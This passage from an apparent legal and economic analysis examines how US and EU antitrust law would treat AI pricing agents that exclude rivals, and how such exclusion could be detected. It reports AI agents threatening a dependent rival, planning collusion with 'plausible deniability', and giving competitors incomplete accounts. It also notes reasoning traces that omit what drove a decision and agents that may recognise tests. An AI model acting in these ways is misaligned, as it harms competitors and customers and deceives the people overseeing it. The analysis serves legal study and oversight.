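In the EU, testing the contested sales alone can be enough, because the Commission can compare price and cost separately for particular customers. It recognises that selective predation is attractive because it costs the dominant firm less. In a 2019 decision against the chip maker Qualcomm, it tested the prices charged to two strategically important customers, and the General Court upheld this approach in 2024. The Commission does not have to show that the low prices covered a large part of the market,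 so the larger shop could not rely on the fact that they applied to only 9 per cent of its sales.

American law is less settled, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on which sales to compare with cost. If a court used the average price across all sales, the smaller shop would lose its case at once. The smaller shop could argue that the contested customers form a separate market, but all of them bought from it when the price war began, so the larger shop would have no share of that market and therefore no monopoly.

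The smaller shop would do better to define the market as all ink buyers and ask the court to test the price on the contested sales alone. *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008) is a partial precedent for this. When a firm discounts a bundle of products, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, attributes the whole discount to the product that faces competition and compares the resulting price with that product's cost. A court would have to extend this reasoning from different products to different customers.

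If the court did so, recoupment might be easy to show, as long as no other firm took the rival's place. Barriers to entry would therefore matter for both market power and recoupment in an American case.

The period over which a court averages the price also matters. The contested customers pay €8 for six months and then €15, an average of €11.50 over the year, so an annual test would miss the price war. If the court instead tested every hour separately, an hour at €8 might count as predation, even though an agent that learns by trial and error occasionally charges a random price.

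An introductory offer shows why it is difficult to choose the period to test. If a new customer pays €8 for the first cartridge and €14 for each of the next 11, the average is €13.50. An ordinary promotion like this would fail a test of the first month alone. The Commission considers the timing of competition and how often firms set prices, but it does not prescribe a fixed period. For software that changes prices many times a day, a month or a quarter would probably be more sensible than the interval between price changes.

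### A threat to cut off supplies

The early version of Claude Mythos Preview threatened to cut off a dependent rival. Neither price test applies directly to such a threat, because it does not involve selling below cost.

American law generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers. In the best-known exception, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that ran three of the four ski areas in Aspen ended a long-standing joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It also refused to sell tickets to that rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company, which appeared to be giving up profitable sales to harm its rival. But in *Trinko* (2004) the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of Section 2 liability.

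The vending agent's threat resembles the conduct in *Aspen Skiing* in that the agent already sold to its rival, presumably at a profit, and was prepared to stop. But the ski company had monopoly power, whereas agents in the Arena can look for other wholesalers online.

Conditions on supply can be easier to challenge than a simple refusal to supply. The newspaper that turned away businesses that advertised on local radio broke the law because its condition kept customers from a competitor. The vending agent demanded control over retail prices. If it had instead required its rival to buy only from it, courts could have examined this as exclusive dealing.

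The EU has two standards for access to supplies. The stricter one applies when a dominant firm refuses to share something it developed only for its own use. The refusal is generally abusive only if what the firm withholds is indispensable to competitors, the refusal would leave them unable to compete effectively, and the firm has no objective justification. The stricter standard protects the firm's freedom of contract and its incentive to invest.

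The weaker standard applies if the dominant firm already supplies others. Under it, the supplies do not have to be indispensable. The Commission gives the example of cutting off an existing customer that competes with the supplier and has placed only ordinary orders. A vending agent that sells drinks wholesale would normally fall under this standard, because it did not acquire the drinks only for its own machine.

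A firm using a learned strategy would still have to be dominant. The Commission can find dominance below a 40 per cent market share if customers generally depend on one supplier. But one dependent customer would probably not be enough if others could buy elsewhere.

A plan that is never carried out is not an abuse, so Claude Fable 5's written intention to make a rival dependent would not by itself break Article 102. But a threat can have an effect before anyone carries it out. If the rival raises its retail price because it fears its machine will be left empty, it is already competing less strongly.

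By complying, the rival could also enter an agreement with a competitor on retail prices. Section 1 and Article 101 would then be a better basis for a case than the rules on exclusion, because neither requires a dominant firm. American courts might still weigh the benefits of the arrangement if they saw it mainly as a condition a supplier sets for its customer.

An agent that sells both wholesale and to the public can exclude rivals that buy from it without threatening them, by leaving too little margin between its two prices. Suppose it sells drinks to a rival for $1.90 each and charges $2.00 in its own machine, and running a machine costs 15 cents per drink. A rival that matched the $2.00 price would lose 5 cents on every sale. European lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and it can be abusive if the supplier is dominant at the wholesale level, even if neither price is unlawful by itself.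 In *linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected such claims where the supplier has no duty to sell to its rival and its retail price is not predatory.

The next table assumes that the firm has the necessary market power and no good justification.

| Conduct | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predator that always covers its total cost | Lawful | Not predatory |
| The same predator with rent to pay | Probably lawful | Illegal if it had a plan to exclude |
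| €8 for contested customers only | Uncertain | Illegal |
| Cutting off a rival that it already supplies | Illegal only in rare cases | Often illegal |
| Wholesale price too close to the retail price | Usually lawful | Often illegal |

### Proposals to change the tests

Several scholars think software has made the American tests outdated. Leslie argues that federal courts should revisit the letter and spirit of predatory pricing law.

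Cheng and Nowag concentrate on recoupment, arguing that targeting could make the requirement redundant in some cases. The options they examine include abolishing the requirement and changing how courts use a firm's actual profits to measure the loss. The measure matters for the ink shop, which still earns €3,800 a month during its targeted price war. A court that looked for a loss in its accounts would find none, even though the shop is giving up €200 a month.

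If the court still averaged all of the larger shop's prices, the smaller shop's case would fail at €13.45 even if the recoupment requirement were abolished. A rule that tested the contested sales separately would make more difference, and it would keep the recoupment requirement for markets that new competitors can enter easily, where that requirement is most useful. Cheng and Nowag also discuss which price courts should compare with cost.

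The main argument for strict tests is that looser ones would lead courts to punish legitimate price cuts. In *Brooke Group*, the Supreme Court reasoned that prices above cost usually reflect lower costs or competition on the merits, and that courts could not control the exceptions without discouraging legitimate price cuts.

The reinforcement-learning experiment gives this argument some support, because welfare sometimes rose when a firm drove out a rival. In our simplified version, firm 0's low price of 0.55 raises its own customers' first-period surplus from 0.060 to about 0.203. A judge who ordered it to charge 0.755 would have removed that benefit to protect two much less efficient firms, though the benefit might not last if the market ran for more periods.

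But the experiment supports caution only about banning low prices that cover a firm's costs. It provides little evidence about whether to drop the recoupment requirement or to test targeted losses separately. If targeted losses were tested separately, the larger ink shop could still offer contested customers €10.50 without any risk.

Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) that software also weakens the case for caution. The article is about collusion, which is hard to prohibit because similar prices may have an innocent explanation. Sethi responds that courts can have experts inspect an algorithm or run it in a simulated market. They can then order a firm to remove the harmful feature without setting its prices or banning useful pricing software.

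An expert could test for predation in the same way, by running the larger shop's software against a simulated competitor that can never go out of business. If the software stopped charging €8, the low price had probably depended on the rival's exit. This evidence would let a court relax the price test with less risk of punishing ordinary discounts. However, the result would depend on how realistic the simulated market was, and a language-model agent might recognise the test.

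*Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) proposes relying less on antitrust law and more on rules about how companies design pricing systems and what data they use. It, too, is mostly about collusion, but limits on data could also prevent some forms of exclusion. If a large shop could not use information about a competitor's finances or customers, its software could not easily time or target price cuts. Such a rule would apply whether prices were above or below cost, which is also its main drawback. The shop would find it harder to offer contested customers €8, but also €11, a price that would save them money and still earn the shop a profit.

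## Intent and responsibility when no person chose the strategy

The larger ink shop's software charges €11, which is between the shop's variable and total costs. If the shop is dominant, EU law prohibits that price only if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. The owner told the software to maximise profit and has never thought about the smaller shop. The software may have followed something like a plan, but no court seems to have decided whether that would count.

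Some rules require proof of the owner's intent, others use it to interpret what a firm did, and under a few it affects only the penalty.

### When a plaintiff must prove intent

In an American case of attempted monopolisation, the plaintiff has to prove a specific intent to monopolise. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Spectrum Sports* and accepted that predatory conduct may be enough to prove the intent, though not the likelihood of success. If a manager sold ink at €8 for six months, and only to one competitor's customers, a jury could infer that the manager wanted the competitor gone.

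This inference relies on what jurors know about people. Bathaee (2018) points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that courts' rules of thumb about intent rest on assumptions about how and why people typically behave. Nobody at the ink shop chose the €8. The owner chose the goal of maximum profit, but nearly every company has that goal, so it can't be a specific intent to monopolise. The claim would probably fail unless the court treated the software's plan as the shop's own, or the owner had noticed the pattern and let it continue.

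A criminal case would be harder still, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offence. Knowing that the conduct would probably harm competition can be enough if the harm then occurs, but an owner who never looked at the prices did not know this.

Asil and Wollmann (2024), in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, argue that a machine's conduct can meet the intent requirement in a cartel case. In their example, a language model writes to a competitor's pricing manager and proposes to collude, the manager agrees, and the model raises its price. They conclude that both firms and the competitor's manager could be criminally liable. A proposal to fix prices has an obvious purpose whoever writes it. Their reasoning would therefore be easier to extend to an email that threatens to cut off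 a rival's supplies than to a price cut, which can have several purposes.

### When intent helps to interpret conduct

American law requires less proof of intent if the firm already has a monopoly. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand did not require a specific intent, writing that "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing". That was a fair assumption about the managers of an aluminium company, but a shop with pricing software could monopolize a market without knowing it. In *Microsoft*, the appeals court considered evidence of intent relevant only insofar as it helped to show the conduct's likely effect.

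Under that approach, the ink shop gains little from having told its agent only to "maximise profit". A manager's email predicting that a rival will run out of money by June is useful evidence because the manager knows the market, but without one the court can still examine the prices, the costs and the rival's finances.

In the EU, the €11 price is an abuse only if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The European Commission can prove such a plan from circumstances as well as from documents. The ink shop's software picks out one competitor's customers, undercuts only for them and stops when the competitor closes. The Commission could argue that this pattern is proof of a plan even if nobody wrote one down. The shop would reply that there can't be a plan unless someone made it.

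### When effects are enough

In the EU, a dominant firm that charges €8, less than its variable cost, is engaging in predatory pricing whatever its owner intended. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Unilever Italia Mkt. Operations Srl v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza* (2023) that an authority can find an abuse if the conduct was capable of restricting competition when it took place, even if it then failed to do so. The authority needs tangible evidence, and the firm gets the benefit of any doubt. That evidence need not show what anyone intended, so a learned strategy is no harder to prohibit than one chosen by a manager.

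Fault matters again when the Commission sets the penalty, since it can fine only a firm that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A dominant shop that let software set prices with no lower limit and nobody checking would struggle to show that it had been careful. One that tested the software thoroughly before using it and stopped it within days might receive an order to change its conduct but no fine.

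| Rule | Role of intent | Firm that only said "maximise profit" |
|---|---|---|
| US attempted monopolisation | The plaintiff must prove it | Probably not liable, unless the software's plan counts as the firm's |
| US monopolisation | It helps to interpret the conduct | Can be liable |
| EU, price between variable and total cost | The authority must prove a plan | Uncertain |
| EU, price below variable cost | It matters only for the fine | Liable if dominant |

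### Opaque software and the search for a reason

Bathaee thinks the problem is serious wherever intent matters. In one of his examples, the creator of a trading program gives it the goal of making a profit and access to a Twitter account. The program learns to repost news articles, some of them false, around the time of its trades. A share price then crashes and the program profits. Investors sue for market manipulation, and the creator truthfully replies that he gave the program a lawful goal and does not know what role the reposts play.

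Bathaee contrasts this with *United States v. Coscia*, which, when he wrote, was the only criminal conviction for spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them). Coscia's programmer testified that the trader had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". When software learns its own strategy, no one makes such a request, and Bathaee concludes that its user will almost never be liable under tests of intended effect.

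Bathaee sees a similar difficulty in cases about a firm's reasons. He argues that if opaque software had made the ski company's decision in *Aspen Skiing*, nobody could tell whether the decision had a legitimate business reason. The company could look for a respectable reason afterwards, such as a late payment, and its rival could not show that this reason had played no part in the decision.

Bathaee's remedy is a sliding scale. Ordinary intent tests still work if people supervise the software and understand it. If it acts alone, liability depends on whether the firm was negligent in testing, limiting or monitoring it. If the software is also opaque and unsupervised, the firm may be liable simply for having used it. When a case depends on why the software made a decision, the firm would have to prove that the decision was justified.

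Shifting the burden of proof in this way seems sensible for a refusal to supply, because a firm can keep a record of why it stopped selling to a customer. It would be riskier for prices, because a firm that had to justify every discount its software offered might set the software to offer fewer.

Bathaee rejects strict liability, under which a firm would be liable even without fault. He argues that a firm can't take precautions against something it can't foresee, and that strict liability might deter small companies from using AI at all. The second argument is weak for exclusionary conduct, since Section 2 and Article 102 apply mainly to firms that already have market power.

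### Judging conduct instead of thoughts

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law does not need to find out what a program intends. The law often judges people without knowing what they actually intended, either by ascribing an intention to them or by comparing their behaviour with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin recommend using both methods for AI and holding the people and companies that use it responsible.

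Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that some rules depend on a person's actual state of mind in order to protect human liberty, and programs have no such liberty to protect. They cite *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the Supreme Court required proof that a man accused of making online threats had understood their effect. Without this protection, people might keep quiet for fear of being prosecuted by mistake. Ayres and Balkin add that people should generally not owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one. If the ink shop would be liable for a manager's €8 campaign, it should not escape liability by delegating the campaign to software.

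But Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, and part of it fits competition badly. They propose that the law presume programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Suppose a shop can supply cartridges for €7 and sells them for €9. It can foresee that a competitor with a cost of €10 will close, so the law would presume that it intended to exclude the competitor, even though it only made a better offer. The threat of a lawsuit may not deter software from cutting prices, but it could lead the owner to set a higher minimum price.

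The standard of reasonable care avoids this difficulty because it concerns what the firm did. A court could examine whether the ink shop tested its software against a rival short of cash, and why it gave the software that rival's accounts.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) describe legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and say it works differently in different areas of law. They, too, reject the idea that the law must examine a mental state. In contract law, the decision to use a system for transactions supplies the necessary intent. If the ink shop's agent emails a supplier and agrees to an exclusive contract, the contract can bind the shop even though nobody there has read it.

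The shop could not disown the contract, which would help a competitor that claimed foreclosure but would not show that the shop had a specific intent to monopolise. Gervais and Nay argue for deciding separately, for each legal purpose, whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Under their approach, holding the shop to the contract would not require finding that specific intent.

Competition law generally leaves conduct alone if it would be profitable without harming competition. Kuenzler (2025) argues in *Personalized Competition Law* that if AI systems exclude rivals just by maximising profit, the law must either stop treating profit-seeking as a sign of lawful conduct or judge firms by outcomes. He suggests making firms liable when they know, or should know, that their AI facilitates collusion or exclusion, with stricter rules for dominant firms.

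The conflict looks overstated for predatory pricing, because the €8 price is profitable only if the smaller shop leaves the market. Kuenzler's point is stronger for a marketplace whose ranking software learns to put the marketplace's own cartridges first because they earn more. That ranking is profitable even if every independent seller survives, so prohibiting it would require the marketplace to give up ordinary profit.

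### What the agent would do if the rival were leaving anyway

A court might be able to test for an agent's reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intent that applies to learning programs and language models. In its simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stay indoors if they were certain to grow without her.

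We can apply this definition to the ink shop's targeted price war over three years, with a unit cost of €10 and no fixed costs. The six months at €8 cost the larger shop €1,200, and the closure then raises its monthly profit from €4,000 to €5,500. If the smaller shop had been certain to close after six months anyway, the larger shop would have earned €1,200 more by keeping its price at €14. The software cut the price to bring about the closure, so by this definition it intended the closure.

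In a different market, the smaller shop has higher costs, and a price of €11 is enough to close it after six months. The larger shop earns an extra €100 a month while it charges €11. Cutting the price would therefore have earned it an extra €600 over those six months even if the smaller shop had been certain to close anyway, so the closure alone does not explain the cut.

| Larger shop's profit over three years | Smaller shop closes only if the price is cut | Smaller shop closes anyway | Smaller shop never closes |
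|---|---|---|---|
| No price cut | €144,000 | €189,000 | €144,000 |
| €8 for six months | €187,800 | €187,800 | €142,800 |
| €11 for six months | €189,600 | €189,600 | €144,600 |

The last column shows the result of the more familiar test of whether the conduct would make sense if the rival were going to stay. The answers are the same in this example, because a price of €8 earns less than not cutting the price, while €11 earns more.

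Unlike Ayres and Balkin's presumption, the definition excludes side effects that the agent foresaw but did not act to bring about. Ward and colleagues imagine that Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still set the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Similarly, an efficient shop can cut its prices for other reasons while knowing that a competitor will close as a result.

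The full definition also covers actions with several reasons, which causes a problem here. If the shop could have both the extra €600 and the closure while still charging €14, that price would be just as good as €11. With only one of those benefits, €14 would still be worse. Both benefits therefore count as intended, even though the shop would have charged €11 if its competitor had been certain to survive. A competition court would do better to use the simple version, because under the full one it would find intent behind many ordinary price cuts by firms that happen to gain from a rival's exit.

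Ward and colleagues show how to apply the idea using only an agent's behaviour, by guaranteeing an outcome and observing whether the agent then acts differently. They told GPT-4, an older language model, to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation when the user had already said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple", so it had not been trying to get the user to say "apple".

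The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look more suspicious, but a naive application of the test would imply that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user. A pricing agent might likewise change its price when it learns that a rival is about to close, perhaps because it expects a rush of new customers.

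Programs that learn by trial and error create the opposite risk. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the end, so under the test it did not intend to get the coin. A Q-learning program that had learned to charge €8 whenever its rival was short of cash might keep doing so after the closure had become certain. Under the test, it would then have no intent to exclude, even though the habit formed only because earlier closures had been profitable. To avoid this, an expert would have to retrain the program in a market where the rival closes regardless and see whether it still learned to charge €8.

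### What a reasoning trace can prove

Language-model agents also produce text that a prosecutor would use as direct evidence of intent if a sales manager had written it. In the Vending-Bench tests of June 2026, Claude Fable 5 wrote that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs reports that earlier in the same run the model had called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation".

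The lines about deniability concern price-fixing. Fable 5's remark about locking a competitor into a dependent relationship is closer to exclusion, but the sentence Andon Labs quotes gives no sign that the model thought the plan was wrong. A plaintiff who combined the two would overstate the evidence of exclusion.

Nobody at the firm writes an agent's reasoning trace, and often nobody reads it, so it is poor evidence of what the owner wanted. It may be better evidence of what the model was trying to do, and a court could treat this as the firm's intent if it accepted that the firm had delegated the decision. Even a court that regarded the trace as mere text could use it to predict the conduct's likely effects, as *Microsoft* uses a manager's email. If an agent wrote that a rival had two weeks' cash left and then cut its prices, the court would learn that the agent had this information, whether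 or not a model can intend anything.

A model's reasoning trace may leave out what changed its decision. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but an innocent-looking trace is a weak defence.

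Sometimes an agent's trace reveals more than the messages it sends. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case where Fable 5 told a competitor that it would not agree to fix prices, while privately planning to match the competitor's prices. Matching a price without an agreement is usually lawful, so the refusal was accurate but incomplete, and a court that saw only the email would have misjudged the plan.

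Selective quotes from traces could be more misleading than selective quotes from emails, because a model often writes down options it then rejects. A plaintiff could take about thirty incriminating sentences from the Arena games in which Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it, and none of them would describe anything the agent did. The court would need the whole trace and a record of what followed.

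A reasoning trace is most convincing when the agent's behaviour supports it. If an agent wrote that it would undercut a rival until the rival closed, and a copy of the agent left its prices unchanged when the rival was certain to close anyway, that would suggest the price cuts were meant to close the rival. Courts should also be careful about counting a trace against a firm only once an employee has read it, because the safest policy for firms would then be not to read traces.

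### When the agent's acts are the firm's

Attributing an agent's acts to a firm is usually easier than attributing the agent's intentions to it. A price on the ink shop's website is the shop's price, whether a person or a program set it. Kuenzler notes that EU law attributes employees' conduct to the firm. Software that a firm runs itself is, if anything, less independent than an employee.

American law reaches a similar result through the law of agency, which makes employers liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Bathaee traces the principle to an example by the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. If a tavern's servant sells a customer bad wine that makes him ill, the customer can sue the owner. The owner never ordered that sale, but he had given a general command to sell wine. An instruction to an autonomous agent to maximise profit looks much like such a command.

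Telling the agent to obey the law may not protect the firm. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's buyer threatened to drop a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. Although the company had told him not to take part in such a boycott, the Ninth Circuit upheld its conviction under the Sherman Act because he had acted within the scope of his job. But the buyer was a person with intentions of his own, so the case does not settle whether a court can attribute a program's plan to its owner.

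Bathaee would hold firms automatically liable for autonomous AI only in dangerous or highly interconnected settings. Elsewhere, he would hold them liable only if they had been negligent, to avoid discouraging useful applications. A dominant firm's pricing might deserve the stricter rule, because its mistakes can permanently remove a competitor.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. Because this is state law, it does not decide how federal courts should apply Section 2.

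### When a vendor supplies the agent

Suppose the ink shop hires an outside company to run its pricing. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice considered a Latvian firm whose subcontractor had helped to prepare its tender. Without the firm's knowledge, the subcontractor used that tender to prepare bids for two competitors. Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors* sets out the three situations in which a firm may be liable for such a provider's part in a concerted practice:

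- The provider was in fact working under the firm's direction or control.
- The firm knew of the anticompetitive aims and intended to contribute to them.
- The firm could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

The last condition matters most for a shop that buys an agent and tells it to maximise profit. If newspapers had already reported that the vendor's agent threatened other customers' competitors, the shop could hardly call a new threat unforeseeable. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells finds this condition less satisfactory than the rest of the judgment. How far the condition applies to exclusion is also uncertain, because *VM Remonts* was about coordination between firms.

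*Unilever Italia* was an exclusion case. Unilever's 150 distributors in Italy made bars and beach resorts sign contracts to buy individually packaged ice cream only from Unilever. Italy's competition authority fined Unilever about €60.7 million, although the distributors had imposed the contracts. The Court of Justice held that a dominant producer can be responsible for its distributors' conduct if they carried out a policy that it had decided alone, rather than acting independently. It gave the example of standard contracts that the producer writes and the distributors cannot change.

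The instruction "Maximise our profit" is much vaguer than a standard contract, so a shop could argue that the vendor's agent chose the strategy independently. This argument would rarely help the shop with prices, because the shop itself sells the ink at whatever price the vendor's software recommends. It would help more if the agent acted in the vendor's name, for example by sending false safety complaints about the smaller shop to a marketplace.

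The vendor is likely to escape the rules on exclusion, since it has no market power over ink. Ayres and Balkin would make companies that design or host risky AI programs liable for failing to reduce foreseeable risks, much as manufacturers are liable for defective products. That could give the smaller shop a claim against a vendor whose software regularly ruined its clients' competitors. But the shop would first need a law that protected it against this kind of loss, and product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property.

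### After the firm finds out

Suppose a report in the third month shows that the software charges €8 only when the smaller shop runs short of cash. If the owner reads the report and leaves the software running, a person has chosen to continue the strategy, which makes intent much easier to prove.

American courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so an owner who suspects the pattern and cancels the reports may be treated as having known about it. Bathaee cites two basic requirements, that the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate action to avoid learning it. He suggests that a trader whose AI keeps placing and cancelling orders could be wilfully blind to spoofing if the trader fails to monitor or limit the AI. An owner who never wondered about the prices would not meet this test, though a court might find the owner negligent.

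The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division addressed such oversight in November 2024, when it updated its guidance on how prosecutors evaluate companies' compliance programmes. Prosecutors consider whether compliance staff understand AI and other new tools and help to deploy them, and how quickly the company can detect and correct the software's bad decisions. The guidance is mainly about cartels and imposes no duties of its own. However, a good programme can influence whether prosecutors charge a company, and the Division's civil lawyers consider many of the same factors. The ink shop could sensibly start by making sure that someone outside the sales team knows why the software receives a competitor's accounts.

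*Personalized Competition Law* goes further and proposes requiring every firm that uses AI to document how its algorithms work, so that authorities can audit them later. Kuenzler expects competition cases involving AI to come to focus more on whether firms had suitable compliance mechanisms than on particular kinds of anticompetitive conduct. This focus would suit a firm that took every reasonable precaution, but a rival excluded by its AI would still want the strategy stopped.

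Another approach is to build compliance into the agent. *Law-Following AI* (2025) makes the general case for designing AI agents to obey human laws. Some safeguards against exclusion are simple, such as stopping the software from pricing below variable cost. A rule against planning to eliminate competitors is harder to write, because the same €11 price may be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason for it. A firm could instead withhold information about rivals' finances from the agent and instruct it never to treat a rival's closure as a benefit. The firm would still have to test whether the agent followed the instruction, because Fable 5 pursued price-fixing after writing that it was illegal.

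## How exclusion by an agent could be detected

An outsider who sees only prices can't easily distinguish an agent that excludes rivals from one that competes hard. Someone with a copy of the agent can tell much more easily, by changing the rival's circumstances and watching whether the agent's prices change. Messages and reasoning traces also help, though training can teach a model to leave out the incriminating parts. Researchers have tried most of these methods on collusion but hardly any on exclusion, so the methods need some adapting.

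### What prices alone can show

The larger ink shop's campaign leaves several signs in market data. The shop prices its ink below cost, makes the cuts when the smaller shop is short of cash, and raises its price after the smaller shop closes.

To compare price with cost, a monitor needs the shop's costs, which an outsider can only estimate, for example from wholesale price lists. If the monitor estimated the cost of a cartridge at €7.50 when it was really €10, a price of €8 would look profitable. The monitor also needs the prices customers pay. When the larger shop offers €8 only to contested customers, everyone else still sees €14, so the monitor would have to collect receipts or open accounts that look like those of the smaller shop's customers. The comparison would also miss predators that always cover their costs, like the one in *Algorithmic Predation*, the four-period experiment with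 reinforcement learning.

Price cuts that coincide with a rival's weakness are more revealing, but the cuts may have caused the weakness, or a fall in demand may have caused both. Dated prices help to show whether the cuts or the weakness came first. The best evidence would come from an event that hurts the rival's finances without affecting its prices or stock. Suppose the smaller shop's bank gets into trouble and cancels all its business loans. An ordinary competitor has no obvious reason to cut its ink price that week, so a cut would be suspicious, especially if the same seller had done the same after similar events in other markets.

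A price rise after a rival exits is weak evidence of exclusion, because almost any seller can charge more when it has fewer competitors. In *Algorithmic Predation*, the surviving high-cost firm raised its price too, although it had not led the price war. The rise also comes too late to prevent the exit.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a competition authority monitors 10,000 online markets, and software is driving out a rival in 20 of them. The authority's screen flags a market when a large seller cuts its price sharply, a competitor leaves within six months and the price then rises. It flags 80 per cent of the markets where software is driving out a rival, but also 3 per cent of the others, which happen to show the same pattern.

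| | Markets | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Software is driving out a rival | 20 | 16 |
| Honest competition | 9,980 | 299 |
| Total | 10,000 | 315 |

Only 16 of the 315 alarms, or about 5 per cent, are genuine. In general,

share of alarms that are genuine = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of markets with a predator, s is the share of predators that the screen catches, and f is the share of honest markets that set it off. When predation is this rare, raising s hardly helps. A screen that caught all 20 predators would still be right only 6 per cent of the time. For half of the alarms to be genuine, f would have to fall from 3 per cent to about 0.16 per cent.

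A second sign could reduce the false alarms. Suppose the authority keeps only the cases in which the large seller cut its price after the rival's finances had worsened, and this removes 90 per cent of the false alarms and a quarter of the genuine cases. Of the 42 cases left, 12 would be genuine, or 29 per cent. But many of the false alarms would have arisen because a competitor was already failing, and those cases are likely to show the second sign too. If the second sign removed only half of the false alarms, 7 per cent of the remaining cases would be genuine.

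The result depends heavily on how common predation is, which nobody knows. If software were driving out rivals in 200 of the 10,000 markets, more than a third of the first screen's alarms would be correct. Either way, the authority could use the screen to choose which firms' software to test, but it would need more evidence before fining any of them.

### Replaying the agent against a weak and a strong rival

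The simplest test needs only a saved copy of the agent and the data it received. An expert runs the copy twice on the same week's data, changing only how much cash the smaller shop has. In the first run the shop is about to run out, and in the second it has plenty. If the copy charges contested customers €8 in the first run and €14 in the second, it is responding to the smaller shop's shortage of cash. It can't be matching a clearance sale, because the smaller shop's prices are the same in both runs.

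Recorded data are enough to test only one decision by the copy. Once the copy charges a different price from the real agent, the data can't show how the customers and the smaller shop would have responded, so a longer test needs a simulated market.

Language models complicate the comparison because they may respond differently to identical data. Tran and Yu ran pairs of copies of the same model with the same random settings. Copies on the researchers' own servers agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of calls, but copies reached through OpenAI's online service agreed in only 23 to 45 per cent. One pair of runs may therefore be weak evidence. If an agent cut its price in 30 per cent of runs against a weak rival and 10 per cent against a strong one, an expert would need about 60 runs against each rival to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

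### Forcing a price cut

In their own test for retaliation, Tran and Yu copy a running market, make one seller in the copy cut its price by 10 per cent for a single period, and compare the other seller's next price with its price in the original. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81, the test lowers one price to 1.63. A rival that matches price cuts will then charge 1.63 in the copy but still 1.81 in the original.

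Any profit-seeking firm reacts somewhat to a rival's price cut. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, a seller that cared only about current profit would match 29 to 44 per cent of the cut, so only a stronger response counts as retaliation. Q-learning sellers cut their prices by 1.3 times as much as the rival had. To check that the test could detect retaliation, Tran and Yu also told a language model to punish price cuts, and the test detected it.

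The test found a difference between models that their prices could not show. Tran and Yu paired some of their trained models with copies of themselves. Models trained against an opponent that copied their prices settled on the same high price as models trained against one that undercut them, and earned almost the same profits. When the test forced a 10 per cent price cut, the models trained against the copying opponent did not respond, while those trained against the undercutting opponent matched the cut in full.

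To test for exclusion, an expert could have the smaller ink shop offer a discount and measure how far the larger shop's agent cuts its price in response, and for how long. Suppose the smaller shop drops from €14 to €12 for a week. If ink buyers behaved like the customers in Tran and Yu's game, a seller interested only in current profit would cut its price by roughly 60 to 90 cents. Matching the €12 price would be a stronger reaction, but many shops match prices. An agent that dropped to €8 and stayed there after the discount ended would be much harder to defend.

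Some suspicious prices come from habit rather than a calculated plan. Tran and Yu checked for this by multiplying every amount of money by ten, which should make no difference to a seller that understands its market. The change altered pricing in six of seven cases among untrained open models. If the ink shop's agent stopped undercutting when an expert restated all the amounts in cents, the agent was probably not following a calculated plan.

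The forced cut lasts only one period, so the test could miss an agent that responds only to large or persistent cuts. The test is cheap, however, as Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's models and ran the other experiments on a shared server with eight graphics cards. It is harder to obtain the copies of the market and the agent that the test requires. Where nobody can copy the market, Tran and Yu suggest building a replica or comparing price cuts across similar real markets, which would give less precise results.

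### Retraining the agent in a market without exit

Neither of these tests shows why the agent learned to charge €8. To find out, an expert could train a second agent in the same way as the first, but in a market that the smaller shop can never leave. If the second agent learns to charge contested customers €14, the original probably learned its low price because the smaller shop could close.

This follows Ordover and Willig's sacrifice test. The less aggressive option is the pricing in a market without exit, as in the predatory incentive measure in *Algorithmic Predation*. *Algorithmic Predation* calculated those benchmark prices without retraining an agent, which is possible in a market with three firms and simple demand. No such formula exists for a real ink market, so a second agent would have to learn the benchmark.

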